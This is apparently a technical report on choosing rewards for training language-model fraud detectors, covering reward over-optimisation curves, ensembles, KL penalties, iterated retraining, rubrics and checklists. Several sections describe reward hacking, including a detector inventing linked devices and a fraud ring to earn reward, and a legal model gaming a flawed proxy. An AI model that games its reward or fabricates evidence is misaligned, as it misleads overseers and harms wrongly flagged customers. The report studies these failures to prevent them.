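*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their probabilities before training are 49%, 49% and 2%. The reward gives 60% weight to true quality and 40% to a misleading feature. In fraud detection, the responses could be an accurate rationale, a vague one, and one that confidently invents a link to a known fraud ring. If only the invented rationale has the misleading feature, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the lowest-quality response gets the highest reward.

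Training multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is its reward, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation. The last column shows how far the model has moved from its original probabilities, as a KL divergence measured in nats.

| Optimisation | Share of invented rationales | Average reward | Average true quality | KL divergence |
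|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0 |
| λ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.3 |
| λ = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.8 |
| λ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 | 3.1 |

The reward model correctly ranks accurate rationales above vague ones, the two common responses, so mild training improves quality by replacing vague rationales with accurate ones. Once few vague rationales remain, the reward can rise further only if invented rationales replace accurate ones. Because the reward rises throughout, it can't be used to tell when quality has peaked.

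### The over-optimisation curves

To measure this effect, researchers need to know the true quality of many responses, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human annotators with a large "gold" reward model, which they used to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

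They tried two ways of optimising. Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, and reinforcement learning trains the model itself. The gold scores followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the original model, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. The fitted number $\alpha$ describes the initial improvement, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the curve bends down.

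Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks, at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning. Optimising further leaves the model worse than it was at the start.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood optimization better. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size.

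Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses outside the range of the training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because this was true in its training data, and then favour answers far longer than any in that data. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If a proxy's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as true quality, half of any gain in score is real, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy's but never drops.

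#### What later work confirmed and changed

The same pattern appears in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Yang and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall with rubric rewards in the rubric-dropout study.

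But an imperfect reward does not always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is still correct, so choosing the highest-scoring response does no harm. The damage depends on whether the errors favour responses that training can make more common.

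Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add a formula for the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not found. In a simplified model, the improvement $\Delta$ in true quality is at most about

$$\Delta \lesssim \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among responses, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given case. The reason is that $M$ comparisons can cover at most $2M$ responses, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. On this formula, the KL budget should be about $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

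Tests of the formula's dependence on data used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 40%.

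Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a mathematical stand-in for reinforcement learning (RL), but did not train a model with RL. A fraud team shouldn't use the budget from that study directly, because Gao and colleagues found that RL uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

### A reward model that sees only the verdict

These curves come from open-ended writing, where a model can produce countless responses to the same prompt. A fraud verdict has only two values. If the reward model receives just the case and the verdict, it can give only two scores for each case, and the rationale can't affect them. As when the reward is a fraud classifier's score, the detector earns the most by giving whichever verdict the reward model scores higher, even when that verdict is wrong.

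Suppose a payment company fits a reward model to its analysts' past decisions, so that the model estimates the probability that an analyst would have given a particular verdict. During one month covered by those decisions, a fraud ring used addresses from a small free email provider, and analysts rejected 90% of orders from that provider. The model learned to use the provider as a shortcut, so for any order with such an address, it gives a verdict of "fraud" 0.9 and a verdict of "legitimate" 0.1.

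The ring then moves on. In the new training set, 1,000 orders come from that provider, and only 60 are fraudulent. Early in training, the detector flags 40 of the frauds and 110 honest orders. By the end, it flags everything:

| | Orders flagged | Average reward | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 150 | 0.22 | 87% |
| End of training | 1,000 | 0.90 | 6% |

These numbers are invented, but the same thing can happen whenever the reward model scores the wrong verdict above the right one. If the provider is a small part of the company's business, the reward model could still agree with analysts on nearly all orders.

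Removing the email address from the detector's input may not fix the problem. If most of the provider's customers live in one country, the detector can use the country instead. The rationales may not reveal the shortcut either. This reward doesn't depend on their content, so the detector can flag an order because of its email provider and give some other reason.

### A reward model that reads the rationale

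If the reward model also reads the rationale, the detector has many more ways to raise its score. Suppose analysts compared pairs of rationales and usually chose those with exact figures and a named type of fraud, because such rationales tended to be right. The reward model would learn to give higher scores to rationales with these features. It also receives the order record, but checking a figure against the record is harder to learn than detecting that the rationale contains figures.

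A loyal customer moves house and orders a laptop to the new address. The detector writes eight rationales, and GRPO turns their scores into advantages:

| Response | Rollouts | Score | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Legitimate", citing five years of undisputed orders | 5 | 1.1 | +0.17 |
| "Fraud", citing only the new address | 2 | 0.4 | −1.41 |
| "Fraud", inventing three linked devices and a fraud ring | 1 | 1.9 | +1.97 |

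Most responses give the correct verdict and have a positive advantage, but training reinforces the invented story almost 12 times as strongly. If training reaches a point where four rollouts contain that story and four give the correct verdict, the invented responses get an advantage of +1 and the correct ones get −1, so training makes the correct verdict less likely.

A reward model that sees only the verdict would score both kinds of "fraud" response the same, so the invented devices would earn no extra reward. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues call traits such as length and a deferential style "survivor features" when they still affect the score after a complex preference has been reduced to one number. Producing more of these traits is often easier than improving the judgement.

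One precaution, as in the repaired card-order rubric, is to always reward a verdict that matches the label more than one that doesn't, and use the learned score only to rank rationales with the same verdict. An invented story could still earn more than an honest rationale for the same verdict, but it could not make a wrong verdict earn more than a right one.

### Do several reward models make gaming harder?

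A team can train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that a response which fools one will not fool the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data, varying only the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. They compared the average score, the lowest score, and an uncertainty-weighted score:

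$$R=\text{mean}-\lambda\times\text{variance}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the penalty for disagreement. The following invented scores, with $\lambda=0.5$, show how the three methods differ:

| Rationale | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Invented, overrated by one model | 7, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 | 1 | −0.7 |
| Invented, overrated by all | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |

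Averaging the models' scores lets a single bad model determine the result, while the other two methods prevent this. No method helps when every model makes the same mistake.

With best-of-n sampling, ensembles of reward models raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. There was no over-optimisation when using the ensemble's lowest score or an uncertainty-weighted score, but there was when averaging the scores with noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and uncertainty-weighted methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to stop it.

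Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning differed. Several exploits still worked against the better ensembles, because all the reward models made similar errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows mathematically that disagreement between models reveals errors specific to one model but not errors they all share.

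An ensemble probably wouldn't remove the email-provider shortcut, since every model fitted to those analysts' decisions would learn it. Adding a model fitted to mature chargebacks should help more, because the chargebacks and the analysts' decisions would label the 940 honest orders differently.

Other methods try to measure the uncertainty of a single reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) observes that GRPO treats uncertain scores like reliable ones, and proposes giving the uncertain ones less weight. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) checks whether a small change to the reward model's parameters would turn a rollout's advantage from positive to negative. These checks would miss a shortcut that the data strongly supported, because the reward model's scores would be wrong but have low uncertainty.

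### What does a KL penalty prevent?

With a KL penalty of weight $\kappa$, which keeps the detector close to a reference copy, training maximises

$$r(x,y)-\kappa\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the detector and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference copy. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping early. It limited how far the model travelled, but the gold score at any given distance was no better. They warned that this might depend on their training settings.

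*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a fine-tuned judge with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight. Coste and colleagues did eliminate over-optimisation with a penalty alone, but this required a weight of 0.2 and substantially reduced performance. When they combined the penalty with a cautious ensemble, a weight of 0.01 was enough.

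A model can game its reward while staying close to the original model, as measured by KL divergence. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO on a flawed proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, and the logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. By the end of training, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 of 320 questions and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

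The KL penalty does especially little to stop a detector from changing its fraud verdicts. If the original detector flags an order half the time, training can make it flag that order every time while moving it only $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats from the original, by keeping only the kinds of rationale that already led to "fraud". Most of Coste and colleagues' RL runs stayed below 150 nats, but many moved much further than 0.69. A penalty loose enough to let the detector rewrite its rationales therefore also lets it copy the reward model's wrong verdicts.

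Some newer work questions whether keeping a model close to its reference copy is the right way to limit reward hacking. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents a method that steers training towards regions where small parameter changes have little effect on the objective. The paper argues that the reward is more accurate there, and the method outperformed a KL penalty across the paper's experiments. Periodically resetting the reference copy also led to such regions. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a model close to its reference while it trains on stored data can increase reward hacking in later online training.

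### Retraining on fresh rollouts

A more direct remedy is to show annotators what the model now writes, collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. From their RL curve, Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds would raise the final gold score by

$$\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k$$

The prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant across rounds. It also implies diminishing returns, since $\log k$ rises by 0.69 in the second round, 0.41 in the third and 0.29 in the fourth.

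*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF, again using a larger reward model in place of people. The gold score eventually fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth, even at large distances. Improvement slowed after the third round for most methods, as the formula would suggest, and a little over-optimisation remained in every version.

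The two choices that mattered most were training each new reward model on comparisons from all rounds, not just the latest, and restarting the language model from its original fine-tuned state in each round. When training instead continued from an over-optimised model, later rounds often failed to repair it. A fraud team should therefore keep the original detector and retrain from it after correcting the reward model.

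The experiments used small models, with 410 million parameters in the language model and at most 160 million in the proxies. Labeling new responses with the gold model also took almost no effort, whereas analysts would have to read a new batch of rationales in every round.

Fresh rollouts are useful for a reward model that scores rationales, because they contain the new wording that earns undeserved reward. In the laptop example, analysts would reject the story about linked devices, and those rejections could be used to train the next reward model. Fresh rollouts don't help a reward model that scores only the verdict, because the detector still has only two verdicts to choose from. More decisions from the same analysts might even reinforce their mistake. A verdict-only reward model instead needs recent cases with reliable outcomes, such as orders from the email provider that nobody disputed.

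### ProFraudGuard

Researchers can also exploit a learned model on purpose to find its weaknesses. In the Amazon workshop paper *ProFraudGuard*, Singh, Kumar and Nagarajan (2026) do this for fraudulent business registrations. When someone opens an account, the company has to assess the risk in under a second, knowing little more than a business name and an email address.

The detector is a classifier built on DistilBERT, a small language model. A larger language model, the generator, writes artificial fraudulent registrations and gets more reward when the detector gives them a low risk score. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, trains only the generator. The detector learns through supervised training on labeled real registrations and on the generator's registrations, which are all labeled as fraud. The study therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning improves a detector directly.

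The generator can easily get a low risk score with useless output. It could copy an honest business, repeat old examples or produce text that isn't a usable registration. Singh and colleagues therefore added three terms to the reward: a penalty for imitating legitimate registrations, a bonus for novelty and a bonus for correct format. The imitation penalty is particularly important because the detector treats every generated example as fraud, so copied honest registrations could teach it to reject real customers.

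Three detectors were tested on about 18,000 registrations that investigators had labelled, all from a month after the training data. The last column is the area under the precision–recall curve.

| Detector | Precision in the riskiest 10% | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on two years of past registrations | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Then trained with examples from an untrained generator | 0.83 | 0.38 |
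| Then trained in the adversarial loop | 0.91 | 0.59 |

The untrained generator made the detector worse because, according to Singh and colleagues, its examples were often badly formatted and too familiar. The adversarial loop gave the best result after six rounds, although the area under the curve fell by almost 11% early on, while the generator was finding the detector's weaknesses.

The loop may not have caused the whole gain, because both updated detectors were also trained on about three months of newer registrations that the first was not trained on. A detector trained on those registrations without any artificial fraud would have shown how much the newer data contributed.

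The 21.51% increase in detected fraud claimed in the abstract combines two gains from one week of registrations. The first detector found 18.46% more cases than Amazon's earlier systems, and the adversarial loop added 3.05%. The projected 17.6% increase in annual savings comes from an offline analysis, not live use.

#### Is the reward really inferred?

Singh and colleagues call their approach inverse reinforcement learning, which normally means working out a reward from examples of expert behaviour. They say the evasion signal is "dynamically inferred" from the detector and that the novelty and format terms are only structural constraints.

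The description fits part of the system. The evasion term depends on a learned model and changes when that model is retrained, so nobody has to list the detector's weaknesses in advance. But the researchers wrote the formula that turns a risk score into reward, wrote the other three terms, and tuned the weights on validation data. The method assumes that fraudsters want low risk scores, rather than inferring their goals from their behaviour, and adds rules to keep the examples useful. "A classifier's score combined with hand-written rules" would be a more accurate name for this reward.

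The paper also says its results confirm the need for all four terms. But it compares a trained generator with an untrained one and never removes one term at a time, so it can't show which terms mattered.

### The model in training and the fraudster

ProFraudGuard's generator imitates a fraudster, who differs from the model that exploits a reward during training:

| | Detector in training | Fraudster |
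|---|---|---|
| What it can change | The verdict and rationale | The payment, registration or message |
| What feedback it gets | A reward for every rollout | Usually only whether the attempt succeeds |
| What it exploits | Errors in the reward model | Errors in the deployed detector |

A detector can game a learned reward model without intending to deceive, because training makes high-scoring responses more common. The people running the training can stop it. A fraudster, by contrast, acts deliberately and continues after the detector goes live.

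The generator is a rough substitute for a fraudster. It learns from the detector's exact scores, which criminals rarely see, and it can invent a registration without operating the business behind it. Real fraudsters may also use methods that neither the language model nor the historical data would suggest. Testing on later, real registrations was therefore the right choice.

Fraudsters can also make a reward model wrong without interacting with it. In the email example, the ring moves to another provider, which has no history of rejected orders, but the reward model still treats the old provider as a sign of fraud. A detector that copies the reward model will then flag the old provider's honest customers and may approve the ring's new orders. Neither a KL penalty nor an ensemble trained on the old data can correct this, because the cases have changed.

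One problem can also lead to the other. If training has taught the detector to rely on the email provider, a fraudster can discover after only a few failed orders that switching providers works. A company whose reward model uses rationales needs recent outcomes to see that fraudsters have changed tactics, and fresh judgements of the detector's rationales to see whether it has learned to earn higher rewards by citing false evidence.

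## How do the two compare when everything else is held fixed?

Both kinds of reward can be gamed, but a fair test could show which one trains the better fraud detector. It would train the same model twice, on the same cases and with the same algorithm, and change only the reward. None of the fraud studies discussed so far does this. Such a test may exist in the scattered work on phishing, scams and money laundering, but the clearest comparisons come from medicine, science and general instruction following.

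In fraud detection, the study by Qu and colleagues comes closest to holding everything else fixed. Their labelled-only and two-branch networks had the same design and the same number of rounds of reward search, and the team ran three training trials of each. But the two-branch network also learned from a classifier's score on blocked payments, so it had nearly three times as many payments to learn from. Its lead in the combined test could come from the extra data as much as from the learned score. A third network, trained on all the payments with a fixed rule such as "agree with the original block", would help separate the two explanations.

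Liu and colleagues at Meta compared content-moderation rewards with and without a rubric, but did not compare either with a fitted reward model. *BLM-Guard* (2026) describes a system for moderating adverts whose reward combines a rule for correct answers, a critique guided by written principles and a format check. Like Meta's reward, this one mixes designs and does not test them against each other.

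### Why errors near the top matter most

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares rubrics directly with fitted reward models. It starts with a theory of which errors in a reward do the most damage. As in the earlier example with three possible rationales, training multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the reward and a smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation.

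Suppose the original model's responses have true qualities spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The reward hands out the same spread of scores, but may give them to the wrong responses. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of the response that receives reward $u$, the average true quality after training is

$$Q=\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\lambda}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\lambda}\,du}$$

The exponential gives most of the weight to the highest rewards. At $\lambda=0.1$, the top tenth of rewards gets 63% of the weight and the bottom tenth gets less than 0.01%. The table applies the formula to a perfect reward and to two faulty ones that each rank half of the responses backwards. Without training, the average quality is 0.50.

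| Optimisation | Perfect reward | Worst half backwards | Best half backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 (KL divergence 0.04) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| λ = 0.2 (KL divergence 0.65) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| λ = 0.05 (KL divergence 2.0) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Under strong optimisation, errors among the best responses remove most of the gain, while the same errors among the worst do almost no harm. Quality in the last column also rises and then falls, as it does when learned reward models are over-optimised. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward can score most responses wrongly and still train a good model if it ranks the best ones correctly.

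The theory assumes that a response's reward depends only on its true quality. Real reward models also give high scores to some poor responses, such as the one with the invented fraud ring in the laptop example. The formula suggests that these matter just as much as good responses with high scores, because the weight depends on the reward a response receives, even when that reward is undeserved. A fraud team checking a reward should therefore read the rationales that score highest.

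### Rubrics against fitted reward models

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 medical questions. For the rubric rewards, GPT-4.1 wrote criteria for each question and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini applied them. For the learned rewards, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GPT-4.1's choices of the better answer in each pair.

Researchers improved the rubrics by showing GPT-4.1 two strong answers and asking for criteria that would distinguish them. In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot and tied at 18 points out of 20. The revised rubric included criteria such as recommending an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis, and the answers then scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

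In the results below, the win rate is how often GPT-4.1 chose the trained model's answer over one from Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. HealthBench is a medical test with criteria written by physicians.

| Reward | Answers used to build it | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | None | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric | One pair per question from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 0.316 |
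| Rubric | Four pairs per question, drawn from 16 models | 34.4% | 0.351 |
| Reward model | One pair per question from the starting model | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model | One pair per question from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Reward model | Both of these pairs | 30.7% | 0.303 |

The better design depends on the data. A reward model fitted to the starting model's own answers beat a rubric written from the question alone. When each design had one Gemini pair per question, the rubric won on both measures. The best rubric beat every reward model, but it also used more answers, from more models, than any of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that rubrics would win if both designs had the same material.

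The rubrics had another advantage, because GPT-4.1-mini was used to apply them to every rollout, while the reward model was a fairly small open model. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, labelled the preferences and judged the win rate. Zhang and colleagues used one model for all three so that differences between models' preferences would not affect the comparison, but the win rate therefore measures agreement with GPT-4.1 rather than with physicians. HealthBench is more independent, although its scoring against criteria may favour models trained on criteria.

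They also tested the theory by measuring how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better, counting ties as errors. Among strong answers, agreement was 40.3% for the rubrics written from the question alone and 47.9% for the best rubrics. Among weaker answers, it was 66.2% and 69.8%. The larger gain among strong answers fits the theory, though not perfectly. Rubrics built from four Gemini pairs agreed slightly more often on strong answers (49.2%) than the best rubrics did, but trained a slightly worse model, with a win rate of 31.4%.

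### The same judge with and without a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues studied what is gained by giving the judge written criteria. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, except in a test that compared judges of different sizes. In some runs, the judge scored each response from 1 to 10 using whatever standards it had learned, while in others it followed a rubric written for the specific question. They did not test a reward model trained on preferences.

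In one experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others. Some runs also used a reference answer, which either the judge or the rubric's writer could read:

| | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The rubric and the reference answer helped about equally on their own, and using both worked best. Rubrics written by physicians scored 34.8%, about the same as rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers. A fraud team with good case notes but no rubric could therefore get much of the benefit by showing the judge the notes.

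GPT-4o-mini also graded the main HealthBench evaluation, so a model that had learned to exploit this judge in training could have scored well without giving better answers. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because it consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers. On that test, rubric training improved accuracy by up to 7% in relative terms over training with the judge without a rubric.

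A short list of generic criteria, used for every question, did worse than rubrics written for each one. Rubrics helped most with the smallest judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, raising the trained model's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the difference was only 0.1 points, so the benefit of rubrics does not change steadily with the judge's size.

### Checklists against general-purpose reward models

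*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares the designs on everyday instructions. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions and scored responses against it, with help from small programs when a requirement was easy to check mechanically. The paper compares this method with two well-regarded public reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the same Qwen model scoring without a checklist.

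The team used each reward to pick the better response from pairs generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then trained that model on the results with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO learns from a fixed set of better and worse responses, so the reward never scores new responses during training. The experiment therefore shows little about how easily each reward can be gamed.

| Reward | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
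|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The first three tests measure whether a response meets explicit requirements. Programs grade IFEval, shown here under its strict scoring, and language models do much of the grading on the other tests. The checklist came first on all three, though on IFEval it barely improved on the untrained model. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure general quality, and Skywork came first on both, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. The paper's title is therefore too broad, because checklists were better than a good reward model at teaching a model to follow stated requirements but worse at teaching it to write answers that a judge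 would like.

On the harder chat questions in RewardBench, a test of reward models, Skywork also picked the preferred response more often than the checklists did (89.9% of the time against 80.7%). But training on Skywork's choices made the model worse at IFEval and FollowBench, so a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark is a poor guide to how useful it will be for training.

#### Results that favour learning

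Xu and colleagues provide the best evidence for learned rewards. They used Rubric-ARM, which learned from preference data how to write and apply rubrics, to train the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model with DPO. The trained model averaged 51.7 across Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, compared with 47.9 for Skywork and 44.1 for the checklists. On IFEval, it averaged 80.4 across four ways of scoring, compared with 78.6 for the checklists.

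The Rubric-ARM paper takes many of the competing figures from earlier papers, which makes small differences unreliable. When two of the InFoBench results were rerun, they scored 2 to 3 points below the published figures. The paper also reports training the model online with GRPO, once with Rubric-ARM as the reward and once with RM-R1, a learned judge that reasons before it chooses. The average score rose from 46.8 before training to 55.4 with Rubric-ARM and 52.3 with RM-R1. A team with enough preference comparisons can therefore use them to improve a reward that still states its criteria in words.

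### What carries over to fraud?

None of these experiments trains a model with an accuracy reward, because open-ended answers rarely have a single label to match. A fraud verdict usually does have one, so the experiments give no reason to use a rubric or a reward model in its place when a reliable label is available. They are more relevant to the rationale, the report at the end of a long investigation, and the note to a human reviewer about why a case needs attention, which have no label.

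*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, supports this division of work. It concludes that rubrics complement checkable rewards and describes a study in which combining the two worked better than using either alone. For escalations, the decision and the note need different rewards. If the team records what reviewers decide, a rule can score the decision by comparing the cost of a review with the loss it prevents. Judging the quality of the note is closer to the open-ended tasks above.

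Medical results may be too optimistic for fraud because GPT-4.1 has learned a great deal of medicine and can write a sensible rubric from a medical question. But when Lin and colleagues gave it card orders, it flagged fraudulent and honest ones at nearly the same rate, so a rubric it wrote from the order alone could easily reward the wrong signs. Gunjal and colleagues' results suggest giving the model that writes the rubric a reference, which in fraud would be a mature label and an analyst's notes on the case.

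The finding about generic criteria is harder to apply to fraud. Medical questions vary widely, while a fraud team applies one policy to every order, so a shared rubric may be less of a disadvantage. Criteria that refer to particular evidence, such as the cancelled orders in the headphone example, would still have to differ from case to case.

### The designs side by side

The table compares four designs on properties a team can check for itself. Entries marked "reasoned" follow from how the design works, not from a measurement.

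| | Accuracy reward | Rubric with a judge | Preference-trained reward model | Fraud classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | A label for every case; Lin and colleagues used 4,900 | Criteria, preferably with a reference answer for each case | Thousands to millions of comparisons | Many labelled past cases, but no label for the case it scores |
| Cost per rollout | Almost nothing (reasoned) | About 0.1 US cents in one experiment | One pass through the model, or more if it reasons first | Almost nothing, since one score serves every rollout on a case (reasoned) |
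| Time to change for a new scam | Hours to months, while labels arrive | Hours to edit the criteria (reasoned) | Days or weeks to collect comparisons and refit (reasoned) | As long as the labels take, plus refitting (reasoned) |
| Can a reviewer read the criterion? | Yes, but it contains nothing about fraud | Yes, though not how the judge interprets it | No | Only the rule that turns the score into a reward |
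| Sensitivity to wrong labels | High | Low, unless the label shaped the rubric (reasoned) | Depends on whether annotators saw the label (reasoned) | Low for scattered errors, high for patterned ones (reasoned) |

The amount of data needed to train a reward model varies widely. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a reward model trained on 5,000 pairs of Gemini answers did worse than one trained on 5,000 pairs from the language model being trained. They note that other teams have succeeded with answers from stronger models, but used up to 20 million examples. Few fraud teams could collect that many comparisons. *SAFE-QAQ* uses a rule-based reward partly to avoid the expense of collecting them.

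*Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run that used a rubric with about seven criteria per question. The run had 50 steps, each with 32 questions and eight rollouts per question, for a total of 12,800 rollouts, and the judge cost about 12 dollars in total. At that rate, one pass over Lin and colleagues' training set with eight rollouts per order would cost about 37 dollars, or somewhat more if the order records are long.

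Other set-ups need far more computation. Viswanathan and colleagues sampled 25 scores for every checklist item, and grading took 92 hours on eight high-end processors, while training took about three hours. Cutting the samples to five reduced grading to 40 hours, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out that judging a full rubric takes more requests as the number of criteria grows, and propose a statistical method for selecting criteria. Zhang and colleagues kept computation down by having the judge answer every criterion in a single request.

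A learned judge can be slower than a rubric. On 100 test prompts, Rubric-ARM took 34 seconds to write and apply its rubrics, while two 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 took 171 and 260 seconds because they wrote out long reasoning.

With either reward, a team must retrain the detector before its live decisions can account for a new scam. Editing a rubric is quick, but the training cases must include the new scam. For example, if callers start asking victims to install screen-sharing software, an analyst might add a criterion that rewards the detector for mentioning it. If no training case involves such software, the criterion can only reward the detector for making up that detail. Reviewers can label the first few cases within hours, which helps an accuracy reward as much as a rubric.

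Readable criteria make errors easier to trace. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that judgements on separate criteria can be turned into a preference between two responses, and that they allow error analysis that a single preference label does not. But readable criteria still need careful reading. Qu and colleagues' reward code converts two of the old risk scores to a new scale and then never uses them, so a reader skimming it might think those scores affected the reward.

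Wrong labels can also enter a rubric indirectly. In the ByteDance study, a language model wrote some of the reference rationales to fit the recorded label. If a team built rubrics from such references, one wrong label would produce a list of wrong criteria, and the detector would get a higher reward for defending the mistake in detail. A single wrong label has little effect on a classifier's scores because the classifier learns from many cases. However, the scores will reproduce any pattern in the errors, for example when customers rarely report a certain scam.

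## What must be checked before each kind of reward is trusted?

Scoring a few deliberately bad responses before training would have revealed many of the faults described so far. Every reward is a program, even when it calls a judge or a classifier, so a team can test it on responses whose correct scores they already know. This costs far less than a failed training run. A reward that passes these tests can still train a poor detector, so the finished detector also needs to be tested against real outcomes.

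### Rules: score bad answers on purpose

These tests suit an accuracy reward combined with a format rule:

| Response to score | Expected result | Fault if the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| The same verdict on every case | About half the accuracy reward on a balanced set | The class mix or the penalties favour one answer |
| "Not fraud", "fraud or legitimate", or two verdicts | No accuracy reward | The program searches for a word instead of reading one verdict |
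| A right verdict with a stray capital or full stop | The full accuracy reward | The program marks right answers as wrong |
| A response that stops before the verdict | No more than a wrong verdict earns | The detector can avoid penalties by not deciding |
| A right verdict with an empty rationale | Less than with a sound rationale, if the team wants rationales | The reward ignores the rationale |
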